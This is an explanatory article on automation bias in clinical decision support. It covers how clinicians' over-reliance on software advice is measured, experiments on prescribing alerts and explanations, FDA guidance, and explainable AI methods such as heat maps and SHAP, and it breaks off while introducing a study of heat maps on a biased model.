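# How opacity, inadequate training and time pressure affect automation bias in clinical decision support

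## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a dose or an alert. Prescribing alerts are a common example. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing system checks the patient's record and shows a warning if the drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor then decides whether to go ahead with the order. Other systems analyze images. A dermatologist uploads a photograph of a mole, the software returns a score for how likely it is to be malignant, and the dermatologist decides whether to remove it.

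Clinical decision support sometimes gives wrong advice. It may give no warning about a drug because the patient buys it over the counter and it isn't in the record, or it may give a low score to an image of a melanoma. Clinicians can often catch such mistakes by checking the advice against the patient's data, a reference or their own independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to let the advice replace this search for and weighing of evidence. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots, formally defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring). A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

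The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the dermatologist removes a harmless mole because the software scored it high. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors are a particular risk with prescribing alerts because, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) points out, prescribers can rely on the alert instead of doing their own checking.

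The rates of omission and commission errors do not necessarily rise and fall together. Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, cites a 1997 aviation experiment with omission errors at 55% and no commission errors, and two other experiments in which commission errors were more common. Commission errors are easier to count because an experimenter can plant a wrong recommendation and record who follows it. An omission error involves no recommendation to follow, so researchers have to compare how many problems people miss with and without the system.

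Researchers usually measure automation bias by over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer who distrusts a bank adviser may still follow the adviser's plan because it seems the best on offer. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

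A questionnaire about trust does not measure how often clinicians accept a system's errors, but researchers often have to rely on one. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-report, and only ten described over-reliance or a related bias.

It is also reasonable to follow a tool that is usually right. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from earlier automation research in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. If the machine's errors follow no pattern that anyone could learn, the best policy is to follow it every time and accept the occasional bad result. Judging case by case helps only when the errors are systematic, as when an image reader does badly on blurred photographs and the user can see the blur. So one accepted error proves little about the clinician,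 who may have examined the evidence carefully and found the wrong advice convincing. Automation bias concerns how people reach decisions, but experiments mostly record only the decisions.

### Measuring it case by case

The crudest measure is agreement with the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an agreement fraction as the number of decisions that match the system's divided by all decisions. Researchers can compute the same fraction for wrong advice alone, but a clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the software might have made that mistake without it.

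To separate the cases, Schemmer and colleagues borrow a procedure from research on human advisers. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. If a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, the case is a negative consultation. They then use two ratios to describe how people handle disagreement with the software.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of cases in which the clinician switched to the right answer, among all cases where the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right.

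Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of cases in which the clinician kept the right answer, out of all cases where the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They exclude cases in which the clinician's first answer matches the software's advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the clinician relied on the software or on their own judgment. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the clinician's first answer is right in 70 and the software's advice is right in 80.

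| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Right in all 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Right in 9, wrong in 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | Right in 11, wrong in 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Wrong in all 8 |

RAIR is 11/22, or 50%. RSR is 9/12, or 75%, and the other three cases are the negative consultations. The clinician finishes with 78 right answers, eight more than when working alone and two fewer than the software alone. The agreement measure gives an alarming-sounding 55%, because the clinician ended up agreeing with the software in 11 of the 20 cases it got wrong. In eight of those 11, the clinician had made the mistake before seeing any advice.

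*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 223 dermatologists each rated 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing a recommendation from a simulated AI. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made five of the 24 recommendations wrong. In 1,384 of the 5,352 decisions, the dermatologist was initially wrong and the advice was right, and the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of these (relative AI reliance, or RAIR, of 10%). In another 569, the dermatologist was initially right and the advice was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 (relative self-reliance, or RSR, of 85.6%).

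That leaves 82 negative consultations, which are 1.5% of all decisions, or 14.4% of the decisions in which a negative consultation was possible. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators, so comparing one study's 1.5% with another's 14.4% would lead to a false conclusion. The dermatologists also ended with a wrong answer in 56% of the cases with wrong advice, nearly always because they had started with a wrong answer. Over-reliance was the smaller problem in this sample. The dermatologists gave up 82 right answers after wrong advice, but kept 1,245 wrong answers despite correct advice. They scored 65%, and would have scored 79% if they had copied every recommendation.

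The ratios are undefined for participants with no eligible cases, so Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reports them only for participants who had at least one. They are also unreliable for participants with few eligible cases. The dermatology experiment had 569, an average of between two and three per dermatologist, so its pooled RSR is more reliable than any ranking of individuals.

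More seriously, the procedure may change what it measures. People who have just committed to an answer have already done the thinking that automation bias is supposed to replace, whereas many tools in use show their advice immediately. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 28 trained pathologists judge the same images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's prediction. However, some answers will differ after two weeks for reasons unrelated to the advice.

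Their pathologists were estimating a quantity, the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, and for quantities there is a finer measure.

Weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the software gives 70%, and the pathologist settles on 42%. The weight of advice is (42 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.3, which means the pathologist moved 30% of the way towards the software's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative value means they moved away from it. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people on average move about 30% of the way towards advice of any kind, and general practitioners in a 2022 study of AI-assisted cancer risk estimates moved about 54%. A rational person would move roughly half-way towards honest advice from an independent source.

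The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Küper and colleagues cut off extreme values at −1 and 1, while others use 0 and 1. A more important limitation is that the formula doesn't include the true value, so the pathologist who moved from 30 to 42 gets 0.3 whether the slide really holds 30% tumour cells or 70%. Weight of advice therefore measures influence, and it can help measure over-reliance only when researchers calculate it separately for wrong advice. When Küper and colleagues did this, they found that dermatologists gave slightly more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, though both averages round to 0.1.

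Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and describe the measures as still fragmented. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, which limits how far their results apply to doctors.

### The early estimates

Clinical papers still repeat old figures. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt searched the literature of several fields, retrieved 13,821 papers and kept 74. The review appeared online in June 2011 and in print the following year, so later papers date it 2012. Goddard's thesis presents the review's numbers in more detail.

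Four of the studies allowed a count of negative consultations, which made up 6% of cases in Friedman (1999), 7% in Westbrook (2005), 8% in Berner (2003) and 11% in McKibbon (2006). Like the 1.5% above, these are shares of all cases. Westbrook's clinicians had only 29% of answers right before they used the system, so losing 7% of cases meant losing about a quarter of their right answers. They still gained far more than they lost, finishing with 50% right. Goddard calls negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias but warns that these counts had no control. No comparison group answered twice without the system, and people do change their minds unprompted. McKibbon's physicians also chose their own electronic reference sources, which differ considerably from software that advises on a particular patient.

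The other famous figure is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but the calculation is in Goddard's thesis, which pools four controlled studies published between 1995 and 2009. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in giving drugs to children when the orders came from a computer rather than being handwritten. Participants who had wrong computer output made the error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for participants without it. The pooled risk ratio is 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

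The 26% is therefore a relative increase. The absolute increase is modest, at about 12 more errors per 100 opportunities, on top of the 42 that occurred without wrong advice. The figure does not mean that clinicians follow wrong advice 26% of the time. Two of the four studies individually have intervals that include no effect. All four compare results with and without wrong output, using software that is now between 17 and 31 years old, and they do not show which circumstances make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

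The review by Goddard and colleagues provided less evidence on the circumstances that affect automation bias. It listed workload, task complexity and time constraint among the factors that influence the bias, and training among the remedies, but the evidence for these was thin. The thesis cites one study in which showing users the system's reasoning improved their reliance, and two on training, one suggesting that it reduces automation bias and the other that it has no effect. Goddard concluded that researchers often postulate the effect but have little clear evidence for it. The studies rarely stated how accurate the software was.

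### What would show that a condition makes it worse

Theories of attention and effort plausibly link three conditions to automation bias. The first is opacity, which means that the user cannot see what a piece of advice is based on. The usual remedy is an explanation, which is anything shown with the advice to indicate its basis, such as a heat map, a list of factors, written reasoning or a citation. The second is a lack of AI literacy training, which teaches how AI systems work, how they fail and how to judge their output. The third is too little time or attention to check the advice, whether because of a deadline or because of cognitive load (the demand that a task and its surroundings place on attention and working memory).

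To show that opacity, inadequate training or time pressure amplifies automation bias, researchers have to vary that factor, for example by putting a time limit on half of the cases or training half of the clinicians. The advice must be right in some cases and wrong in others, and clinicians must accept the wrong advice more often when the factor is present.

Much of the evidence people cite on automation bias does not show whether opacity, inadequate training or time pressure makes it worse. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 experiment with a decision-support tool named ADIS, clinicians reached 62.5% accuracy when the tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The paper calls this gap characteristic of automation bias. The gap does suggest that the advice influenced clinicians, but if the tool failed on harder cases, some of the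 difference comes from the cases themselves. Neither this gap nor the much steeper drops in accuracy in a mammography experiment, described in the 2026 narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?*, can on its own show that any of the three factors increased the influence of the advice.

Even when researchers do vary the condition, a drop in accuracy can be mistaken for an increase in automation bias. Suppose the clinician in the 100 invented cases now has a time limit, and hurrying makes their own readings less accurate. On the 20 cases with wrong advice, their first answer is right only 8 times instead of 12, and they keep 6 of those 8 correct answers. Accuracy after wrong advice falls from 45% to 30%, but RSR is still 75%, so the clinician is no more likely than before to abandon a correct answer.

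Accuracy can also rise while over-reliance grows. Suppose the hurried clinician's first answers are as good as before, but the clinician relies more on the software, keeping 6 instead of 9 of the 12 right answers that the software contradicts and accepting 17 instead of 11 of its 22 useful corrections. Negative consultations double from three to six, but the total number of right answers rises from 78 to 81. A trial that reported only the total would show an improvement. On balance the change would be an improvement, unless the three additional patients who lost a right answer had more at stake than the six additional patients who gained one.

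Experiments on automation bias need to include correct advice as well as wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows advice from how well the person can tell good advice from bad, and an experimental condition may affect either. If acceptance of right and wrong advice rises together, people are relying more. If only acceptance of wrong advice rises, they have become worse at telling good advice from bad, which is harder to defend. Remedies also need to be tested with correct advice, because a training course that taught doctors to reject everything would eliminate over-reliance but make the software useless. In data from an art task, Liu found that participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

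Few clinical studies allow such a comparison, and researchers have studied the three conditions very unequally. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, searched for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 in which at least 30 health professionals used AI decision support and the researchers examined some further factor. They screened 5,850 articles and kept 45. Expertise was a factor in 34 of these, explanations in 19, knowledge of AI in four and available time in one. The factors listed for the 45 studies do not include workload or interruptions.

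Only two of the review's 45 studies measured agreement with wrong advice. Thirty-three measured performance, mostly as accuracy, and 18 recorded what clinicians did with the advice. According to the review's listing, those 18 include 11 of the 19 studies of explanations but only one of the four on AI knowledge, and they do not include the single study of available time. The scarcity is partly due to the review's cut-off of 30 participants, which removed 222 articles at the last stage of screening. The cut-off would also have excluded the study by Rosbach and colleagues, which varied time pressure and counted negative consultations among 28 pathologists.

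## When clinicians check advice and when they do not

Suppose a doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The combination can cause severe muscle damage, but the prescribing software shows no warning because another clinic prescribed the simvastatin and never added it to the shared record. The doctor can still catch the problem by asking what else the patient takes and looking up clarithromycin in a drug reference.

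Opacity, inadequate training and time pressure affect whether the doctor checks the software's advice, not whether the advice is right. If the screen doesn't list the medicines the software compared, the doctor can't see that simvastatin is missing. If nobody taught the doctor that the software compares only recorded medicines, the lack of a warning seems reassuring. A doctor who knows all of this may still not check when six people are in the waiting room.

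### Checking in a prescribing experiment

Most experiments record what people decided but not whether they checked the advice. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) uses records of both from the group's 2017 experiment on electronic prescribing. The participants were 120 medical students in Australia, all in the last two years of their degree. They read short patient scenarios and entered the requested drugs into a simulated prescribing system, leaving out any they thought unsafe. Each scenario contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The alerts were scripted, not generated by an AI model.

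Each student completed six scenarios: a short one with three drugs and a long one with eight for each of three conditions, which were correct alerts, wrong alerts and no alerts. In the correct-alert scenarios, an alert appeared when the student ordered the dangerous drug. In the wrong-alert scenarios, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one, so a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. In the control scenarios, the researchers switched the alerts off and told the students so.

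The system included a drug reference, and the researchers logged which entries each student opened and for how long. Conditions for checking were good. The students had no time limit, and the researchers had told them that the alerts could be wrong, shown them how to use the reference, and instructed them to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

| Alerts | Opened the entry for the dangerous drug | Prescribed it after opening the entry | Prescribed it without opening the entry | Prescribed it overall |
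|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% | 77.1% |

Each row covers 240 scenarios. With wrong alerts, students looked up the dangerous drug about a third as often as they did with no alerts at all. But 49% of the time they still opened the reference entry for the safe drug that the software had falsely flagged, which is close to the rate for the dangerous drug when the software flagged it correctly. It looks as if the alerts determined which drugs the students checked, and the students assumed a drug was safe if there was no alert.

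Students also spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened at least one entry, the share was 34% with no alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones.

Students who checked less made more errors. With wrong alerts, students prescribed the dangerous drug 83% of the time if they hadn't opened its entry and 46% of the time if they had. With false alerts, the rates of wrongly leaving out the safe drug happened to be the same, 83% for students who hadn't opened its entry and 46% for those who had. With correct alerts, looking up the dangerous drug made almost no difference, because the alert had already identified the problem.

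The researchers decided which alerts each student saw, so the software caused the fall in look-ups. But the students chose whether to look things up, and those who opened the right entry may have been more careful to begin with. That could explain part of the gap between 46% and 83%. Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that the reduced checking caused errors.

But fewer look-ups can't explain the whole rise in omission errors, from 47% without alerts to 77% with wrong ones. If the students with wrong alerts had opened the entry as often as they did without alerts, and had kept the error rates in the bottom row of the table, they would still have prescribed the dangerous drug about 65% of the time. On that calculation, the missing look-ups account for 12 of the 30 extra percentage points, or only 7 with the error rates in the top row. Much of the rest comes from students who never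 opened the entry. Without alerts, such students still avoided the dangerous drug 42.5% of the time, presumably because they knew or suspected that it was unsafe. With wrong alerts, they avoided it only 17.2% of the time. They seem to have also stopped checking the prescription against their own knowledge, which logs can't record.

### Checking as a choice

One explanation is that people skip a check when it doesn't seem worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe over-reliance as a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, often without being aware of it. Accepting the advice takes no effort, so on this account people accept it whenever checking is hard or the reward is small.

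Researchers tested over-reliance on AI with paid online workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, participants without the drawn route accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The drawn route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, and made no difference on the small ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but didn't find one. In their later studies, over-reliance fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more.

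Few clinical explanations make an error as obvious as a line through a maze wall. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro et al., 2026) still cites the maze study for the claim that explanations help only when they make checking easier. Explanations can also make checking harder. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies et al., 2023) tested CORONET, a tool that advises on hospital admission for cancer patients with COVID-19, on 23 health professionals. For some of them, the explanations added effort and increased over-reliance.

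A simple rule shows how opacity, inadequate training and time pressure fit into this account. It is a simplification, and the numbers below are invented. A clinician checks when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance, as the clinician sees it, that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as L.

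| Situation | q | d | L | q × d × L | c | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Opacity halves d | 0.05 | 0.3 | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Poor training lowers the believed q | 0.02 | 0.6 | 100 | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| Time pressure doubles c | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 3 | 4 | No |

The clinician stops checking in all three cases, but only the poorly trained one is wrong about the software's error rate. If the true rate is still 5%, telling this clinician so would be enough to get them to check again. The clinicians facing opacity or time pressure already know the error rate. A lecture on automation bias would not change any of the numbers they weigh when deciding whether to check, but a more informative screen or a longer appointment would.

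The rule also obscures a conflict of interest, because the clinician does the work of checking but the patient suffers the harm if nobody checks. A clinician who counts the patient's harm as 60 instead of 100 gets 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8, and stops checking even with a transparent tool, good training and plenty of time. But c does not just reflect laziness, since the minutes spent checking one patient's prescription come out of another patient's appointment.

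Real checking is more complicated than this. A clinician can read a reference entry properly or skim it, and a faulty check can lead them to reject good advice. Opacity probably raises c as well as lowering d, because reconstructing the basis for a recommendation takes longer than reading a stated one.

### Checking as a matter of attention

The rival account attributes unchecked advice to where clinicians direct their attention, not to a judgment that checking isn't worth the effort. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains automation bias together with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People attend to the manual tasks because those won't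 get done otherwise, while the automated task seems to take care of itself. A doctor who is entering orders while answering a relative's questions doesn't think to verify that no alert was needed.

Researchers could test whether clinicians skip checks by choice or through lapses of attention. If skipping a check is a choice, people should check more when they learn that the stakes are higher or the software is less accurate, even if nothing else changes. If it is a lapse, that information should have little effect, and a competing task should reduce checking even when there is ample time for both. People whose attention has lapsed should also miss errors right in front of them and have trouble remembering which advice they checked. A good experiment would vary the stakes and the competing task separately, record what participants open and where they look, and ask them after each case whether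 they had checked.

Nobody in the prescribing or maze experiments did all of this. The effect of payment in the maze studies supports the idea that people choose whether to check. But participants worked on one maze at a time with nothing competing for their attention, so the studies were unlikely to detect the kind of lapses that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

The prescribing experiment seems to support the attention account, since many students opened the right entry and prescribed the dangerous drug anyway. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and cite an earlier proposal that automation leads people to put less mental effort into the information they look at. In their separate analysis of cognitive load, students who made omission errors reported a lower load than the others, which fits that proposal. The comparison with the control scenarios is weaker evidence.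 Students missed the danger after opening the entry in 17 of 37 cases with wrong alerts (46%) and 40 of 113 cases with no alerts (35%), but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance. Some students may just have had trouble applying what they read to the patient.

The choice account can also explain most of these findings. Skimming an entry takes little effort and has a low d, and L was close to zero for the students, however dangerous the drug, because no real patient could be harmed. If people can weigh effort against harm without being aware of it, a doctor's report that checking never came to mind doesn't rule out a choice. Both processes probably occur. The remedy depends on which one dominates, because making checks easier will do little for a clinician who doesn't think of checking. Reminders may not be enough either, since according to Lyell and colleagues automation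 bias has persisted even when researchers prompted users to verify.

### Why better software gets less checking

More accurate software lowers q, the believed error rate, which makes checking less worthwhile under the rule above. If d is 0.6, L is 100 and c is 2, checking is not worthwhile when q is below 3.3%.

Suppose the software gives 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. Clinicians check them all and catch 30 of the 50 errors, so 20 reach patients. The developer then reduces the error rate to 3%. Checking is no longer worth the effort, so the clinicians stop and all 30 errors reach patients, ten more than before the software improved. Without checking, the error rate has to fall below 2% before patients do better than they did with the original software. Under the rule, the change to 3% is still a gain, because the ten extra errors add 1,000 units of harm and the clinicians save 2,000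 units of work, though patients might disagree. Real clinicians wouldn't all stop checking at the same threshold, so the effect would be more gradual.

Lyell and colleagues cite earlier automation research in which highly reliable systems increased automation bias. PSQH's patient safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports that people become less likely to question automation at a perceived reliability of only 70%. That figure comes from a 2007 paper, and one threshold is unlikely to hold for every tool and kind of decision.

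Clinicians can also come to underestimate how often the software is wrong. A clinician who accepts wrong advice without checking often never finds out, because the patient recovers anyway or gets worse for what looks like another reason. The software then seems to be right nearly every time, so checking seems even less necessary and the next error becomes harder to discover.

The errors that remain are probably harder to catch, too. Developers tend to fix common and obvious failures first, which leaves unusual cases and wrong answers that look right. Clinicians also get less practice at recognizing errors. Someone who sees 20 recommendations a day will meet about one error a day if 5% are wrong, but only about one every 50 working days if 0.1% are. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment around the first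 failure after a long run of correct automation, and distinguished wrong advice from missing advice. Missing advice should be harder to notice after such a run, since the screen looks no different.

Nearly all experiments on over-reliance include far more errors than a usable product would make, because researchers need enough errors to count. The alerts were wrong in half of the assisted prescribing scenarios analyzed in 2019, and the dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues saw wrong advice in five of 24 cases. Participants who notice several errors in an hour have good reason to start checking, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in practice. The lack of real patients may have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

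### The FDA's position

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

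The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, recommends that developers meet this criterion by explaining in plain language which patient information the software uses, how they developed the algorithm and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show relevant gaps for each patient, such as missing or unexpected data. The doctor prescribing clarithromycin would benefit from seeing which medicines the software had compared, but someone who doesn't know what else the patient takes can't tell that the list is incomplete.

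The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision isn't urgent, and users have the time and training to assess the evidence. The software still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell which details from the record it considered or which variables most influenced its suggestions. They also lack the information to judge whether the results from testing the software apply to their own patients.

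The FDA also states that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the user doesn't have enough time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion, however clearly it presents its reasoning. This is one reason that sepsis and stroke alarms are devices, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on a similar tool that predicts future cardiovascular risk without the 24-hour limit.

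The evidence behind the statement about urgency is thin. The FDA cites only a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference, and no clinical experiment. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency has moved its test for time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. But the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

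Failing a criterion leaves software under FDA oversight as a medical device but doesn't ban it. Software that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion, so tools that assess skin lesions or tissue slides are devices no matter how well they explain their results.

The FDA says software that warns about drug interactions and contraindications can qualify for the exemption if clinicians can review the basis for the warnings. The students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference in the same system and were told to trust it over the alerts. When the alerts were wrong, they opened the entry that would have shown the danger in 37 of 240 scenarios.

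## Opaque predictions and the explanations added to them

Many decision support tools return only a result, such as the label "malignant", a 72% risk of pneumonia or a dose of 14 units of insulin. (Language models can also write out reasons and cite sources, which raises separate problems.) Three things can prevent a clinician from seeing where the result came from.

A prediction may be opaque because the model is too complex to follow. A neural network that reads X-rays performs millions of arithmetic operations on each image, and even its developers can't translate these into medical reasoning. The vendor may also withhold information, such as which patients the model learned from, or the interface may not show what the prediction is based on. A risk score that adds up points for age, blood pressure and breathing rate is easy to work out by hand, but if the screen shows only the total,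 the user can't see that someone entered the wrong blood pressure.

The remedies differ too. The developer of the risk score only has to display the points. A vendor that withholds the basis for its predictions has to disclose it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, recommends asking whether researchers studied the tool in similar patients, how they defined the outcome it predicts and what they compared it with. Analyzing a single prediction can't answer those questions. Only complex models need the techniques known as explainable AI. Clinical experiments on opacity mostly test those techniques, so they provide little evidence about vendors that withhold information or screens that show only a result.

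### How software produces explanations

The most common explanation for an image is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the areas that most influenced the result. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of them used a heat map method called Grad-CAM. It works on networks whose last stages contain a set of small grids, often 7 by 7 cells. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for pneumonia, say, would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and uses this as the grid's weight. For each cell,

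heat = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

where a is the strength of each pattern in that cell and w is the weight of its grid. The software then stretches the result over the X-ray.

A heat map colours the parts of an image where the model found its evidence, so a clinician can check whether the colour falls where the disease would be. But the map doesn't show what the evidence was. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. If the heat map marks the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, they will assume the model used it, but the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

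For data in tables, such as blood results, the usual explanation lists how much each factor contributed to the prediction. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used one of this kind, called SHAP, with a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients at an Italian emergency department needed admission. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. For example, a model might predict a 20% chance of admission for the average patient. Given only one patient's age, it predicts 30% for that patient. Given only their C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, it predicts 40%, and given both it predicts 60%. Age adds 10 percentage points if it is included first and 20 if it is included second, so its contribution is the average, 15. C-reactive protein adds 20 or 30, so its contribution is 25. Together they account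 for the full rise from 20% to 60%.

With this list, a clinician can spot a wrong input, such as a blood result from the wrong patient, or notice that an important finding is missing. The contributions describe how the model calculated its prediction, not what caused the illness. They also leave out how factors combine. In the example, the figures 15 and 25 don't show that each factor matters more when the other is present.

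Software can also retrieve similar cases. The network reduces every image to a list of numbers. The software then finds the stored images whose lists are closest to the patient's and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. Clinicians can judge whether the cases are alike, but two images can be close by the network's measure because of the lighting or the camera. A related method, the counterfactual, changes the patient's image as little as possible until the prediction flips, which shows the clinician what the result depended on.

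A confidence score estimates how likely the advice is to be right but doesn't give the reasons for it. Neural networks' scores are usually too high, so developers adjust them until, for example, about 80% of the predictions marked 80% are correct. One way is to divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the outputs for "melanoma" and "harmless mole" differ by 3, the unadjusted confidence is 95%. Dividing the outputs by 2 lowers it to 82%.

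A confidence score gives clinicians nothing to check against the patient, but it could help them choose which advice to check. In the previous section's rule, it gives them a separate q for each case. It is doubtful that they use it this way. In their 2024 experiment, Chanda and colleagues showed clinicians adjusted scores, and the clinicians rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 when the system's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. Jackson and colleagues describe a study of heart-attack diagnosis from electrocardiograms in which certainty scores improved accuracy overall but reduced it when the displayed certainty was high.

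### Why an explanation may be wrong about the model

Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning that separate software works out the explanation after the model has made its prediction. The explanation is an approximation and may not match the model. Bergomi and colleagues checked two methods against their admission model on 50 cases. SHAP matched the model's output in all 50, and the other method, which builds a small decision tree around each patient, matched it in 48. In the other two cases, clinicians would have read reasons for a decision the model hadn't made. Matching the output is also a weak test, because many different rules can give the same answer for one patient.

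Chanda and colleagues used a more demanding test in 2024. They substituted random values for the pixels that the heat map marked as important and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output barely changes, those pixels can't have mattered much.

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. Chanda and colleagues trained such a model on 3,611 images in which dermatologists had marked recognized features of melanomas and harmless moles, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. The features shown on the screen are therefore the actual basis of the diagnosis, and a dermatologist can look for each one. The way the network detects a feature, such as a grey pattern, remains opaque.

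In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) added a separate output for the diagnosis to the next version of their model so that they could use training images without marked features. The model performed better on new images, but the features it lists no longer have to be the reason for its diagnosis.

### Heat maps on a biased model

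An accurate explanation of a badly flawed model should be the easiest kind to use, because it exposes the flaw. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an online experiment run between April 2022 and January 2023. The 457 participants, whose median age was 34, were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

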